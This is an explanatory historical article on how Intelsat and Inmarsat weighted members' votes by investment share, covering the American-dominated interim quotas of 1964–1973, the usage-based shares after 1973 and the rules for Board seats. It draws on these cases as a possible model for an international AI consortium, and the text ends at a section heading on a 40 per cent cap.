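# Voting by investment share in Intelsat and Inmarsat, and its use as a model for an international AI consortium

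## What were Intelsat and Inmarsat, and who belonged to them?

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. It began in 1964 as a partnership among a small group of countries, most of them American allies, and grew to more than a hundred members. Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization, began doing similar work for ships in 1979. States created both organisations by treaty, but the members dealt with each other much as shareholders in a company do. Each member put up part of the capital, owned a matching share of the system, and voted in proportion to that share on most business questions. The size of a member's share came to depend on how much it used the satellites.

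Writers on AI governance have turned to Intelsat because they want a precedent for several countries jointly building a technology of commercial and strategic value, on terms the leading country would accept. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, presents Intelsat as such a precedent, alongside the more familiar examples of the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

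### Satellites and earth stations

A communications satellite receives a signal from an antenna on the ground, amplifies it, and sends it down to another antenna, perhaps on the far side of an ocean. The installation on the ground, with its link to the local telephone network, is called an earth station. The satellites and the equipment that tracks and commands them make up the space segment. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), or Intelsat Agreement, the organisation owned only the space segment, and members built and owned their own earth stations.

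A system divided in this way needs partners abroad, because a satellite over the Atlantic is of no use to a caller in New York unless somebody in Europe has built a station to receive the call. Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a short history for NASA, describes dishes from the early 1960s that were 100 feet across, had supercooled amplifiers, and cost as much as $10 million each in 1960 dollars. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had stations when the first commercial satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965. Early Bird could carry 240 telephone calls at once or a single television channel, while the first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, carried 36 calls.

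The choice of orbit also affected who could take part. A satellite nearly 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot, and a handful of such satellites can cover the globe. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, so a low system needs many more of them and more elaborate ground stations to track them. Engineers understood the lower orbits better in the early 1960s, and a low system would probably have connected the United States with Europe sooner. The high orbit suited countries with little traffic and little money because its ground stations could be simpler and cheaper.

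### Why the United States wanted partners

In 1960 AT&T, which owned most of the domestic telephone service in the United States and almost all of the international service, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental satellite, to be followed soon after by a working system. According to Whalen, the American government did not yet have a policy for responding to the request.

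AT&T had been developing lower-orbit satellites, and most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to reach anywhere else. The historian Slotten concludes in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity* that private carriers in general, if left to themselves, would probably have served the profitable routes to developed regions. AT&T was also used to negotiating directly with foreign governments, but the State Department wanted to handle negotiations this important itself.

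Another motive was the space race. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. According to Forethought, President Kennedy asked his aides two days after that flight how the United States could win. Vice-President Johnson proposed a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May. The United States was already ahead in satellite communication. Forethought says it also wanted to reach the developing countries first and keep them from turning communist.

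Prestige and worldwide reach are well documented as American aims in the official record, but the anti-communist purpose, though plausible for 1961, rests on later accounts. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), a brief for talks with European governments in Rome, lists eight American objectives. They include a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership" and attention to service for less developed countries, but none mentions communism or the Soviet Union.

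Historians also disagree about how much the government contributed. Forethought credits the Defense Department and NASA with much of the early technology. The publisher's summary of Whalen's book *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* gives most of the credit to AT&T and the Hughes Aircraft Company, and describes Washington's intervention as a show for the world. Government and industry both contributed to the three experimental projects of the early 1960s. AT&T built Telstar and paid NASA to launch it, while NASA contracted with RCA for Relay and with Hughes for Syncom, the high-orbit design that prevailed.

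The Defense Department favoured private ownership of the new system because it expected legislation to be slow, while the State and Justice Departments favoured public ownership. Congress reached a compromise in August 1962 with the *Communications Satellite Act*, which authorised a private, profit-making corporation under government regulation. That corporation, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), represented the United States in the international system and also managed it during the system's first years.

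Several provisions of the Act kept AT&T from taking over the corporation. The telephone and telegraph carriers together could own no more than half of the voting shares. They elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. No single carrier could vote for more than three candidates. Kennedy (1962) said in *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, "No single company or group will have the power to dominate the corporation." When Comsat sold its first ten million shares in June 1964, half went to the public and half to 163 carriers. According to a company chronology, COMSAT (1978), AT&T held 2,895,750 shares when it sold its stake in 1973, about 29 per cent of that first issue.

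Congress had declared that the United States would build the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", and had told the President to make sure that foreigners could take part, but it had not said how. The Act did not oblige Comsat to share ownership or votes, and it allowed further American systems where the national interest required them.

In February 1964 the State Department was still weighing two forms of foreign participation. Other countries could lease channels on American satellites, which would be simpler to negotiate and would leave the most managerial control with the United States, or they could invest and become part-owners. American officials had first considered only investment, then warmed to leasing when several European governments showed an interest in it. European interest in investment revived after Britain indicated that it might put in money.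 The United States had therefore committed itself to an international system before it chose joint ownership, and Europe's willingness to invest helped lead to that choice.

The same officials thought European participation was desirable if the system was to be commercially viable, and they wanted one global commercial system rather than several competing ones. They had asked the Soviet Union several times whether it wanted to discuss the idea, but had received no positive reply and did not intend to wait for one. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

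### Parties and Signatories

Delegates from 18 nations settled Intelsat's terms in Washington in July 1964, and two linked agreements opened for signature there on 20 August. Governments signed the first, the interim agreement. The second, the Special Agreement, covered money and operations. Either a government or a telecommunications body it chose could sign it. For example, according to the text published by the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, the interim agreement took effect for the Philippines on 30 November 1966, and the Special Agreement took effect the same day for the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation.

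This arrangement solved a practical problem. Congress had required the United States to participate through a private corporation, Comsat, while in much of Europe a government post office ran the telephones. A treaty open only to states would have excluded Comsat, and an ordinary commercial contract would not have satisfied governments that thought more than telephone business was at stake. French officials had insisted before the Rome talks that strong national interests were involved.

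The negotiators of 1971 kept the two levels and called their members Parties and Signatories, terms that both organisations went on to use. A Party was a state that had joined the treaty. A Signatory was either the state itself or the public or private telecommunications entity it designated to sign the second document, the Operating Agreement. The Signatory supplied the capital and had a share in the organisation's business decisions. Under the Intelsat Agreement, each country's own law governed relations between the Party and its designated entity.

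An investment share is a Signatory's percentage of the capital and ownership. The Intelsat Agreement fixed it as "corresponding to its percentage of all utilization of the INTELSAT space segment". A Signatory that accounted for 5 per cent of all use by Signatories therefore held a share of about 5 per cent. It contributed about that proportion of new capital, and it received repayments and a return on its money. Even a Signatory that made no use of the satellites had to hold a small minimum share, so a country could belong before it had an earth station. (Between 1964 and 1973 members had held quotas, fixed in advance from forecasts of traffic, which gave Comsat more than half of the votes.)

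Users did not have to invest in the satellites. Investors and non-investors all paid utilization charges, at the same rate for the same type of use. At the start of 1978, COMSAT counted more than 100 member countries and about 120 countries, territories and possessions with full-time service.

The same chronology puts the number of original members at eleven. They were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states, and others joined quickly. The UK Parliament's record of the *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964) lists Algeria, Barbados, Cameroon, Ceylon, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia and Iraq among the parties.

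Intelsat, which histories often date to 1964, could not at first legally own anything. Comsat described the 1964 body as a consortium. Under the interim agreements, the investors owned the satellites jointly, in undivided shares. The Operating Agreement, reproduced by the legal database CyLaw, records this in the clause that transferred the property. The 1971 treaty made Intelsat a legal person, able to make contracts, go to court and own the satellites itself.

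### Inmarsat and the governing bodies

Inmarsat used the same structure for maritime communications. Ships far from land had depended on radio, and the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) was meant to improve distress and safety communications as well as ordinary business and private ones. Its Signatories also invested and held investment shares. Ships of all nations could use the system, even if their governments had not joined. Inmarsat could own or lease its space segment. It began by leasing capacity on Comsat's Marisat satellites and Europe's Marecs series, and did not launch its own satellite until October 1990.

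Both organisations had one body for states and a smaller one that ran the business. Intelsat also had a general meeting of its investors, at a level between the two.

| Organisation | Body | Who took part | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Interim Communications Satellite Committee | Representatives of the investors | Governing the system, with Comsat as manager |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Assembly of Parties | All member states | General policy, long-term aims, changes to the treaty |
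| | Meeting of Signatories | All Signatories | General rules on earth stations, capacity and charges |
| | Board of Governors | Representatives of Signatories, mainly those with larger shares | Decisions on the satellites and the business |
| | Executive organ | Permanent staff | Daily management, under the Board |
| Inmarsat, from 1979 | Assembly | All member states | General policy and long-term aims |
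| | Council | 22 representatives of Signatories | Decisions on the satellites and the business |
| | Directorate | Director General and staff | Daily management, under the Council |

### From the first agreements to privatisation

The early system grew fast, though more slowly than its sponsors had promised. When negotiations ended in July 1964, President Johnson (1964) expected satellites launched in 1966 and 1967 to provide global coverage. Intelsat achieved global coverage in mid-1969. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, it had three satellites over the Atlantic and three over the Pacific by then, and a seventh over the Indian Ocean completed the coverage days before the broadcast of the first moon landing.

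The interim agreements had always provided for renegotiation, and talks on permanent terms opened that same year. The resulting definitive agreements entered into force on 12 February 1973, according to the heading of the treaty text in Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act |
| February 1963 | Comsat comes into existence |
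| August 1964 | Intelsat's interim agreements open for signature and take effect |
| April 1965 | Early Bird, the first commercial satellite, reaches orbit |
| July 1969 | Intelsat completes global coverage |
| August 1971 | The definitive agreements open for signature |
| February 1973 | The definitive agreements replace the interim ones |
| September 1976 | States conclude the Inmarsat Convention in London |
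| July 1979 | The Inmarsat Convention enters into force |
| Around 2000 | Members turn both organisations' satellite businesses into private companies, Intelsat's in 2001 |

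## How did the United States control Intelsat from 1964 to 1973?

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee was Intelsat's only governing body until early 1973, and the United States held more than half of the committee's votes. Comsat cast those votes and also managed the satellite system. Comsat could pass a routine decision even if every other member opposed it, but it needed some support from them on fourteen more important matters. An American negotiator later told the COMSAT History Project that the organisation in those years was "very much a creature of the United States".

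### How the negotiators set the quotas

A member's quota determined how much of the cost it paid, how much of the space segment it owned, and how many votes its representative cast. An annex to *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the official British printing of both 1964 agreements, lists the quotas of the 19 countries that the negotiators expected to join at the start.

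According to Forethought, the negotiators worked from estimates of international telephone traffic, of which the United States had more than any other country. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure further because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico qualified. The agreements give the resulting percentages but no formula, so they neither confirm nor contradict this account.

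Investment shares could have been based on something other than telephone traffic. Soviet officials raised this with an American group in Geneva in June 1964, two months before the agreements opened for signature. Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, reproduced in the State Department volume *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, records their complaint that the plan gave the United States majority control on the basis of telephone calls, with little regard to television. It also records the American answer that the country which had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. Because the Americans appealed to technological leadership rather than traffic, their answer suggests that American officials would have wanted a majority under any measure.

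The table lists the quotas from the annex. The system's estimated cost in the agreements was $200 million, so each quota also indicates roughly what that founder expected to pay. The last column shows how far each quota would fall if later members took the largest share open to them.

| Member | Quota in 1964 (per cent) | Part of $200 million | Quota after full dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122.0 million | 50.6 |
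| Britain | 8.4 | $16.8 million | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million | 2.3 |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million | 1.8 |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 | $11.4 million | 4.7 |
| Later members | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |

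These percentages did not depend on actual use of the satellites. In August 1964 there was no use to measure, because Early Bird was still eight months from launch. The agreements also had no procedure for recalculating quotas once traffic records existed. A quota could still change when members joined or left, or when a member declined to pay its part of any spending above $200 million.

In 1965, Early Bird served the North Atlantic and COMSAT counted only five countries with access to it, but Australia and Japan already had 4.75 votes between them. If anything, quotas could affect use, since the Committee had to give them "due consideration" when it allotted satellite capacity. Quotas also affected income, because members received the part of the utilization charge that covered capital in proportion to their quotas, regardless of how much they used the system.

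Forethought's summary table describes the interim system as weighted voting "based on usage", although the accompanying text explains that the usage was an estimate. Regular adjustment of shares to measured use came up later, in the talks on permanent terms. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a document from those talks, describes one such scheme, in which members' shares would have been adjusted every year.

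### Who had a seat

A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for its own seat on the Committee. Nine of the 19 founders, those named in the table, qualified. The other ten could form groups whose combined quotas reached 1.5 per cent, and each group's joint representative cast all of its votes. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 per cent, as did Spain and Portugal. Austria, Ireland and Vatican City had only 0.6 per cent among them, so they would have needed a larger partner.

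The agreement also let members keep their seats when newcomers reduced their quotas. A Scandinavian group that started with a quota of 1.5 per cent would have kept its representative after newcomers had brought it down to 1.3 per cent, though the representative would have cast fewer votes.

### How far newcomers could reduce the American quota

Any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, could apply to join. Each new member reduced all existing quotas by the same proportion, but the negotiators capped the newcomers' combined original quotas at 17 per cent. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent, the founders would keep 83 per cent, and the American quota would fall from 61 per cent to 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

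The United States started with 61.0 per cent, according to the annex and *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note published by the American Society of International Law. Forethought gives 60.1, probably a transposition of the last two digits. The 19 quotas add up to exactly 100 with 61.0, but to 99.1 with 60.1. Starting from 60.1 would also make the US minimum 60.1 × 0.83, or 49.9 per cent, which is less than half and contradicts the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 that Forethought gives.

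The American minimum was perhaps slightly higher than 50.6 per cent in practice. The 17 per cent limit applied to newcomers' *original* quotas, and the quotas of those that joined early would shrink along with the founders' when others followed. For example, if some countries entered with 10 per cent and others later entered with 7 per cent, the founders would keep 0.90 × 0.93 of the total, or 83.7 per cent, and the American quota would fall to 51.1 per cent.

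The American quota could still fall further if Comsat chose not to contribute its part of spending above $200 million, because the members who paid instead would gain quota at its expense. The same rule allowed Comsat to increase its quota if other members declined to pay.

### What the majority could decide alone

Under the agreement, the Committee had to try for unanimity, which it usually reached, according to Forethought. When it did not, a majority of the votes cast settled most questions, and the United States had that majority by itself. It could therefore decide whether to approve an earth station, how to allot capacity, and what general policies Comsat had to follow as manager. Comsat also cast the US votes, so it could set its own instructions even if every other member objected.

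Comsat could not hold a meeting by itself, though, because a quorum required representatives whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 8.5.

Fourteen listed matters needed more than a majority. They included:

- the type of satellite system, the main parts of the budget, large contracts and launches
- the charge for using the satellites, general standards for earth stations, and calls for additional money
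- the quotas and financial terms of new members, withdrawals, and amendments to the Special Agreement
- the Committee's rules of procedure and Comsat's fee as manager

On these matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. With the United States at 61, a proposal needed 73.5 votes. The other founders together had 39, so no such proposal could pass without American consent. The United States would have kept this veto even without a majority, as long as its quota stayed above 43.75 per cent. Its guaranteed 50.6 per cent mattered for routine decisions, which it could win alone.

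After 60 days without agreement, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for four kinds of decision: the choice of satellites for the first global system, and any particular budget category, contract or launch needed for that system or for the experimental satellites before it. The next table shows which groups could supply this margin, using the original quotas.

| Members voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
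|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Japan, Australia, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The European founders had 30.5 votes altogether, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5. When the margin was 12.5, support from the three non-European countries left the United States four votes short, so a united Europe could block a proposal. But if Italy and Switzerland, which together had 4.2 votes, also sided with the United States, the proposal could pass without Britain, France or West Germany. Those three had 20.6 votes but could not block a proposal by themselves, because the United States could get 18.4 votes from the other members.

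At the lower margin, even a united Europe could not block a United States proposal if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it, because their combined 8.5 votes were exactly what the United States needed. Those votes were also just enough for a quorum, so a European walkout would not have stopped a meeting that the other three attended. But Europe could block the proposal by winning over any one of the three, so in that situation Japan's 2 votes mattered as much as Canada's 3.75.

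The 60-day rule did not apply to the rest of the list, so a united Europe could indefinitely block decisions on charges, new members' quotas, additional money or Comsat's fee, at least while the original quotas lasted.

New members changed this balance, because their entry reduced every founder's quota but left the margins at 12.5 and 8.5. The first newcomer of any size would have put Canada, Japan and Australia below 8.5. Europe stood to lose more. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European founders could give the United States the whole 12.5, and the European founders could no longer block a listed decision by themselves. (A few newcomers, such as Greece, were European too and might have taken their side.)

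At full dilution, the members other than the United States would hold 49.4 per cent. The United States would then need about a quarter of their votes for a listed decision, compared with nearly a third at the start. New members thus brought the American quota closer to half but made it easier for the United States to find allies. Europe had some protection early on, because admitting new members was a listed decision.

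### Why Europe negotiated as a bloc

European governments had begun to organise before the talks on quotas. They met in May, July and November 1963 to discuss whether and how to join the American system. By February 1964, when the U.S. State Department prepared its brief for Rome, the European Conference on Satellite Communications had 22 member governments.

European countries had little prospect of building a competing system. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build one but gave up the idea because their technology was too far behind. The State Department had similarly expected that it would be several years before any European country could launch a communications satellite on its own rocket, and many more before Europe could match the American system.

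Europe had bargaining power because the Americans needed earth stations abroad, or at least permission to build them. They also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each state had one vote. If a European government negotiated alone, it could withhold only its own cooperation, and the Americans could look for easier partners. Together, the Europeans could refuse to cooperate unless the terms were acceptable to all of them.

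Comsat tried to avoid a joint negotiation. In March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the company preferred to deal with countries one at a time or, failing that, with a small group. Chayes had proposed informal bilateral sessions to Ambassador Ortona, who was writing for the European Conference. Ortona replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that Britain and France agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe together. Later that month Chayes announced that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April.

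Forethought says that negotiating with a bloc suited the United States overall because it was faster than a series of bilateral talks. It may have turned out that way, but according to Chayes, the company had pressed for bilateral talks until its insistence irritated the Europeans.

The Europeans also had reason to worry about how Comsat would use its control. During the same weeks, Comsat was discussing a system it would share with the Defense Department, which might have taken half the capacity. American officials presented the idea in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome. A British official reported that the European Conference considered it a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part. Chayes pointed out that the Defense Department now had its own reason not to annoy the Europeans, whose objections could ruin the plan.

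### Who else was at the table

According to Forethought, the United States decided within a month of the Communications Satellite Act to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations. American officials expected developing countries to favour one vote per state and feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to cause delay.

When the Soviet Union agreed to talks, Chayes recommended holding them in June. He wrote in a memorandum excerpted by the State Department that negotiations with the Europeans and others should by then have advanced far enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal".

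Forethought also says that Washington insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. But according to the State Department's brief, the Europeans themselves invited Canada to the Rome meeting, so American pressure can explain only Japan's and Australia's presence there. The voting rules still fit the idea of a counterweight well. The three countries' quotas add up to exactly 8.5, the number used for both the quorum and the lower margin. The agreements do not explain why the negotiators chose that number, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

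### What each side obtained

The United States obtained a majority that newcomers could not remove, a veto over every listed decision, and the role of manager for Comsat. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements, and the new rules on contracts did not apply to such orders. The other members agreed to pay their share of what Comsat had already spent. Members could freely use inventions made under Intelsat contracts within the Intelsat system, except those relating to rockets, where the Americans had their most important lead over Europe.

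European governments gained influence over the listed decisions, including approval of contracts above $500,000, and their industries gained some prospect of work. If competing bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the Committee and Comsat were to distribute contracts among the members in rough proportion to their quotas. This rule was probably worth less than it appears, because it applied only to comparable bids, and in 1964 only the United States had developed and launched a communications satellite.

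Members could also nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs. No member had to contribute to costs above the planned $200 million, and a special conference would meet before spending went past $300 million.

Europe also gained a promise to renegotiate. COMSAT News (1969) attributed the agreements' temporary form to rapid technical change, but American officials had predicted before the Rome talks that Europeans might demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for accepting Comsat as manager.

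The quotas also gave the United States a veto over when its majority would end. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the permanent treaty could take effect only when two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had joined it. The other members did not hold enough of the quotas to meet that requirement without the United States.

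## How did the 1971 agreements turn use of the satellites into votes?

From February 1973, a member's vote in Intelsat depended mainly on how much it used the satellites. Once a year, Intelsat recalculated the investment shares from utilization charges, and each share set the weight of a vote on the Board of Governors. Several adjustments affected how use was converted into votes, so a Signatory's share of the investment could be larger than its share of the vote.

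Articles 6 and 7 of the Operating Agreement contain the rules on shares and money. The rules on seats and votes are in Article IX of the treaty between the states, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*.

### From charges to investment shares

Intelsat measured each Signatory's use of the satellites by the charges it owed, which put telephone calls and television on the same scale. It divided each Signatory's charges for the previous six months by the number of days they covered to get an average daily charge. A Signatory's investment share was its percentage of the total of all Signatories' average daily charges. Intelsat left other users' charges out of this calculation.

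The yearly calculation took effect on 1 March, so it normally covered the 181 days from the start of September to the end of February. It divided each Signatory's charges by its days of use, which gave a new user its full share almost at once. Suppose the Signatories' daily charges totalled $200,000. A Signatory that owed $1.81 million for the whole period averaged $10,000 a day and received a share of 5 per cent. A Signatory that started using the satellites 100 days before the end of the period and owed $1 million also averaged $10,000 a day, so it received the same share.

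Intelsat did not count a Signatory's charges toward its share if they covered fewer than 90 days. Otherwise, a Signatory that leased a lot of capacity for a few weeks would have received a share based on its busiest days.

Each Signatory had a minimum share of 0.05 per cent, equal to $250,000 at the Operating Agreement's initial ceiling of $500 million on the members' net capital and outstanding commitments. The Board could raise the ceiling by a tenth, and the Meeting of Signatories could raise it further. When the minimum gave small users a share above their percentage of use, the other Signatories' shares shrank in proportion.

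Shares could also change between one March and the next. When a Signatory joined or withdrew, Intelsat adjusted the others' shares in proportion to what they already held. A Signatory could ask for a new calculation once it had been paying for use through its country's first earth station for 90 days.

The agreements took effect less than six months before 1 March 1973, so under Article 6 Intelsat skipped that date and made its first yearly calculation in March 1974. Until then, members held the initial shares that Intelsat had calculated for the day the agreements took effect. In the sixty days before that day, Comsat had to send prospective members a weekly estimate of those shares, so they knew roughly how much they would own.

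Because the agreements measured use by charges, any change in relative prices moved some ownership, and therefore votes, from one group of users to another. The Board of Governors set the charges and chose the units for measuring each type of use. If it had doubled the price of television and left the price of telephone circuits alone, the Signatories that sent the most television would have gained investment share and votes without sending anything more. The Board could not favour one member by name, because the rates were the same for everyone, and it had to follow the general rules on charges that the Meeting of Signatories laid down.

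### What a share cost and what it returned

Intelsat used its income first to pay operating costs, then to repay the Signatories' capital and pay them for its use. The Board had to keep the rate of return on that capital as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, after allowing for risk.

The Signatories carried a real financial risk, at least on paper. If income did not cover operating costs, the Board could call on them for the difference. They also had to cover legal claims that insurance or other arrangements did not meet, even if this took them above the capital ceiling.

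Because shares moved every year, the members needed a way to settle up with each other. Under Article 7, a Signatory whose share rose paid for the increase, and a Signatory whose share fell received money. The amount was the change in the share multiplied by the value of the system:

Payment = (new share − old share) × value of the system

Intelsat valued the system by taking the original cost of its assets and subtracting accumulated depreciation, loans and other debts. It then added any return on capital that it still owed the members, or subtracted any it had overpaid. For example, suppose the assets had cost $600 million, depreciation came to $250 million, debts to $60 million and unpaid returns to $10 million. The system would be valued at $300 million. A Signatory whose share rose from 5 to 6 per cent would pay $3 million, and one whose share fell from 5 to 4 per cent would receive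 $3 million. Payments and receipts balanced because the shares always added up to 100 per cent.

This price was based on the depreciated cost in the books, with no premium for control. In an ordinary company, a shareholder with enough votes to influence decisions can refuse to sell or hold out for a higher price. A Signatory whose traffic grew more slowly than everyone else's could normally do neither, so it lost shares, and the votes attached to them, at book price.

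Intelsat used the same formula in 1973 to move from the old quotas to the first investment shares. A member whose new share was smaller than its last quota therefore had less voting power and got some of its capital back.

### Asking for a smaller share

Signatories that used the satellites more had to invest more capital, and some might have preferred not to. Article 6 let a Signatory ask to forgo some or all of an increase in its share, but it could not ask for a share smaller than the one it already held.

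Intelsat granted a Signatory's request for a smaller share only as far as other Signatories agreed to take more. Suppose a Signatory's share was due to rise from 4 to 6 per cent and it asked to stay at 4. Two others, which had held 12 and 6 per cent, offered to take as much as necessary. Intelsat would divide the 2 points between them in proportion to their previous shares, giving the larger 1.33 points and the smaller 0.67. If the two offered to take only 1 point between them, the first Signatory would go up to 5 per cent. If several Signatories asked for reductions and the offers fell short, each would get part of the reduction it asked for. The arrangement lasted until the following March, when Intelsat recalculated all the shares.

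A Signatory that accepted a larger investment share also received more votes. So even under the original rules, a member willing to invest more could have somewhat more voting weight than its traffic alone would have given it, if other members had turned down part of their shares.

In April 1995 the Meeting of Signatories approved two changes to these rules (English text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 1995). One allowed any Signatory to ask for a smaller share, whether or not its use was growing. The other capped a Signatory's share at 150 per cent of its percentage of use, so a Signatory with 10 per cent of all use could hold up to 15 per cent if others wanted less.

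The new ceiling was probably added because every member could now give up part of its share, and without a limit a few keen investors could have built up much more ownership than their traffic justified. The ceiling conflicted with the minimum share for a Signatory that made no use of the satellites. It had to hold at least 0.05 per cent, but its ceiling, 150 per cent of its use, was zero. The minimum presumably prevailed, because the treaty between the states requires even a Signatory with no use to hold a minimum share.

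The changes took effect on 11 September 1996, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Amendments to articles 6 and 22 of the Operating Agreement* (1995), about three weeks before they would have lapsed under the eighteen-month limit in Article 22. Under that article, an approved amendment could be brought into force by two-thirds of the Signatories if they held two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 per cent of the Signatories regardless of their shares. The amendment then bound every Signatory, including those that had not accepted it.

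Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002* gives a different date for the amendments' entry into force in Colombia, 5 November 2001, the day Colombia deposited its ratification. Under Article 22, the amendments had by then applied to Colombia's Signatory for five years.

In April 1996 the Meeting of Signatories approved an amendment to the agreement, according to the Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de Internationale Organisatie voor Telecommunicatie-satellieten "INTELSAT"* (1996). Under the amendment, the Board could let other organisations, chosen by Signatories or Parties, hold investment shares on terms the Board decided. The consolidated text in Colombia's decree does not include this amendment, so it may never have taken effect.

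### How a Signatory got a seat on the Board

A Signatory voted on the Board through a Governor, and it could obtain one in three ways. JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the treaty text on the Japanese space agency's website, gives the conditions:

- A Signatory with a large enough investment share had a Governor of its own.
- Two or more smaller Signatories could share a Governor if their combined investment share was large enough.
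- Five or more Signatories from the same region could share a Governor however small their investment shares were.

The Board could have no more than two regional Governors from any one region and no more than five altogether. If too many regional groups applied, the Meeting of Signatories first chose the group with the largest share in each region and then filled the remaining places in order of combined share.

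The share required for a seat on the Board depended on a ranking of Signatories, whereas the interim agreements had used a fixed 1.5 per cent. At first, the required share was whatever the thirteenth-largest Signatory held. After that, the Meeting of Signatories reset it every year, aiming for about twenty Governors, not counting the regional ones. If the Board had between twenty and twenty-two, the threshold stayed at the same place in the ranking. If it had more, the threshold moved up to a larger Signatory, and if it had fewer, it moved down to a smaller one. This let the Board stay about the same size as members joined and everyone's percentage shrank.

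The regional seats helped the smallest investors most. Five Signatories with the minimum share could send a Governor to the Board even though they held only 0.25 per cent between them, a sixth of what a group had needed under the interim agreements. Their Governor had very few votes by weight but counted as much as any other when a decision depended on the number of Governors.

A Signatory or group kept its seat until the next yearly decision, even if its share fell in the meantime. A group lost its seat early only if members left and the remaining members no longer met the conditions.

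### Which traffic counted for votes

A Governor's voting participation depended on the investment share of the Signatory or group the Governor represented, but only on the part of that share that came from certain kinds of traffic. This traffic included international public services such as telephone calls, telegrams, data and television relays.

Two kinds of domestic service counted on the same basis as international service. One was traffic between parts of a country separated by foreign territory or the high seas, such as calls between the American mainland and Hawaii. The other was traffic between areas with no adequate land connection because exceptional natural barriers made one impracticable. The Meeting of Signatories had to approve the second kind in advance.

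A Signatory got no votes for ordinary domestic traffic or for specialized services, which included radio navigation, weather research and satellite broadcasts for direct reception by the public.

Suppose all the Signatories' daily charges came to $200,000. A Signatory that paid $16,000 of this had an investment share of 8 per cent. If $4,000 of its charges came from ordinary domestic telephone calls, only the other $12,000 counted towards its vote on the Board, and its Governor had a voting participation of 6 per cent. The Signatory still supplied 8 per cent of new capital and received 8 per cent of the payments to investors.

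Ordinary domestic use did not shift votes between the other members either. Ignoring the cap, if Intelsat had only two Signatories, each with $100,000 a day of international traffic, each would hold a 50 per cent investment share and half the votes. If one then added $50,000 a day of ordinary domestic traffic, its investment share would rise to 60 per cent and the other's would fall to 40, but only 40 of the 60 points would count for voting. The two would still have equal votes, and the Signatory with the domestic traffic would provide more of the capital.

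The agreements do not give a reason for this rule. One likely effect was to stop a large country from gaining voting weight by moving its domestic calls onto the satellites. A Signatory could not get around the rule by giving up only the non-voting part of its share, because any reduction applied proportionally to all its types of use. If the Signatory with 8 per cent reduced its share to 6 per cent, its voting participation fell from 6 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

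Small members received one concession. If a Signatory with the minimum share of 0.05 per cent belonged to a group represented by a Governor, Intelsat treated its whole share as if it came from traffic that counted toward votes, even if the Signatory had sent none.

The votes also lagged behind the traffic. New shares took effect for financial purposes on 1 March, but for votes on the Board only on the first day of the next ordinary Meeting of Signatories. In 1995 and 1996 that meeting was in April. A Governor voting in March 1996 therefore still had a vote weighted by traffic from September 1994 to February 1995.

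### The 40 per cent cap

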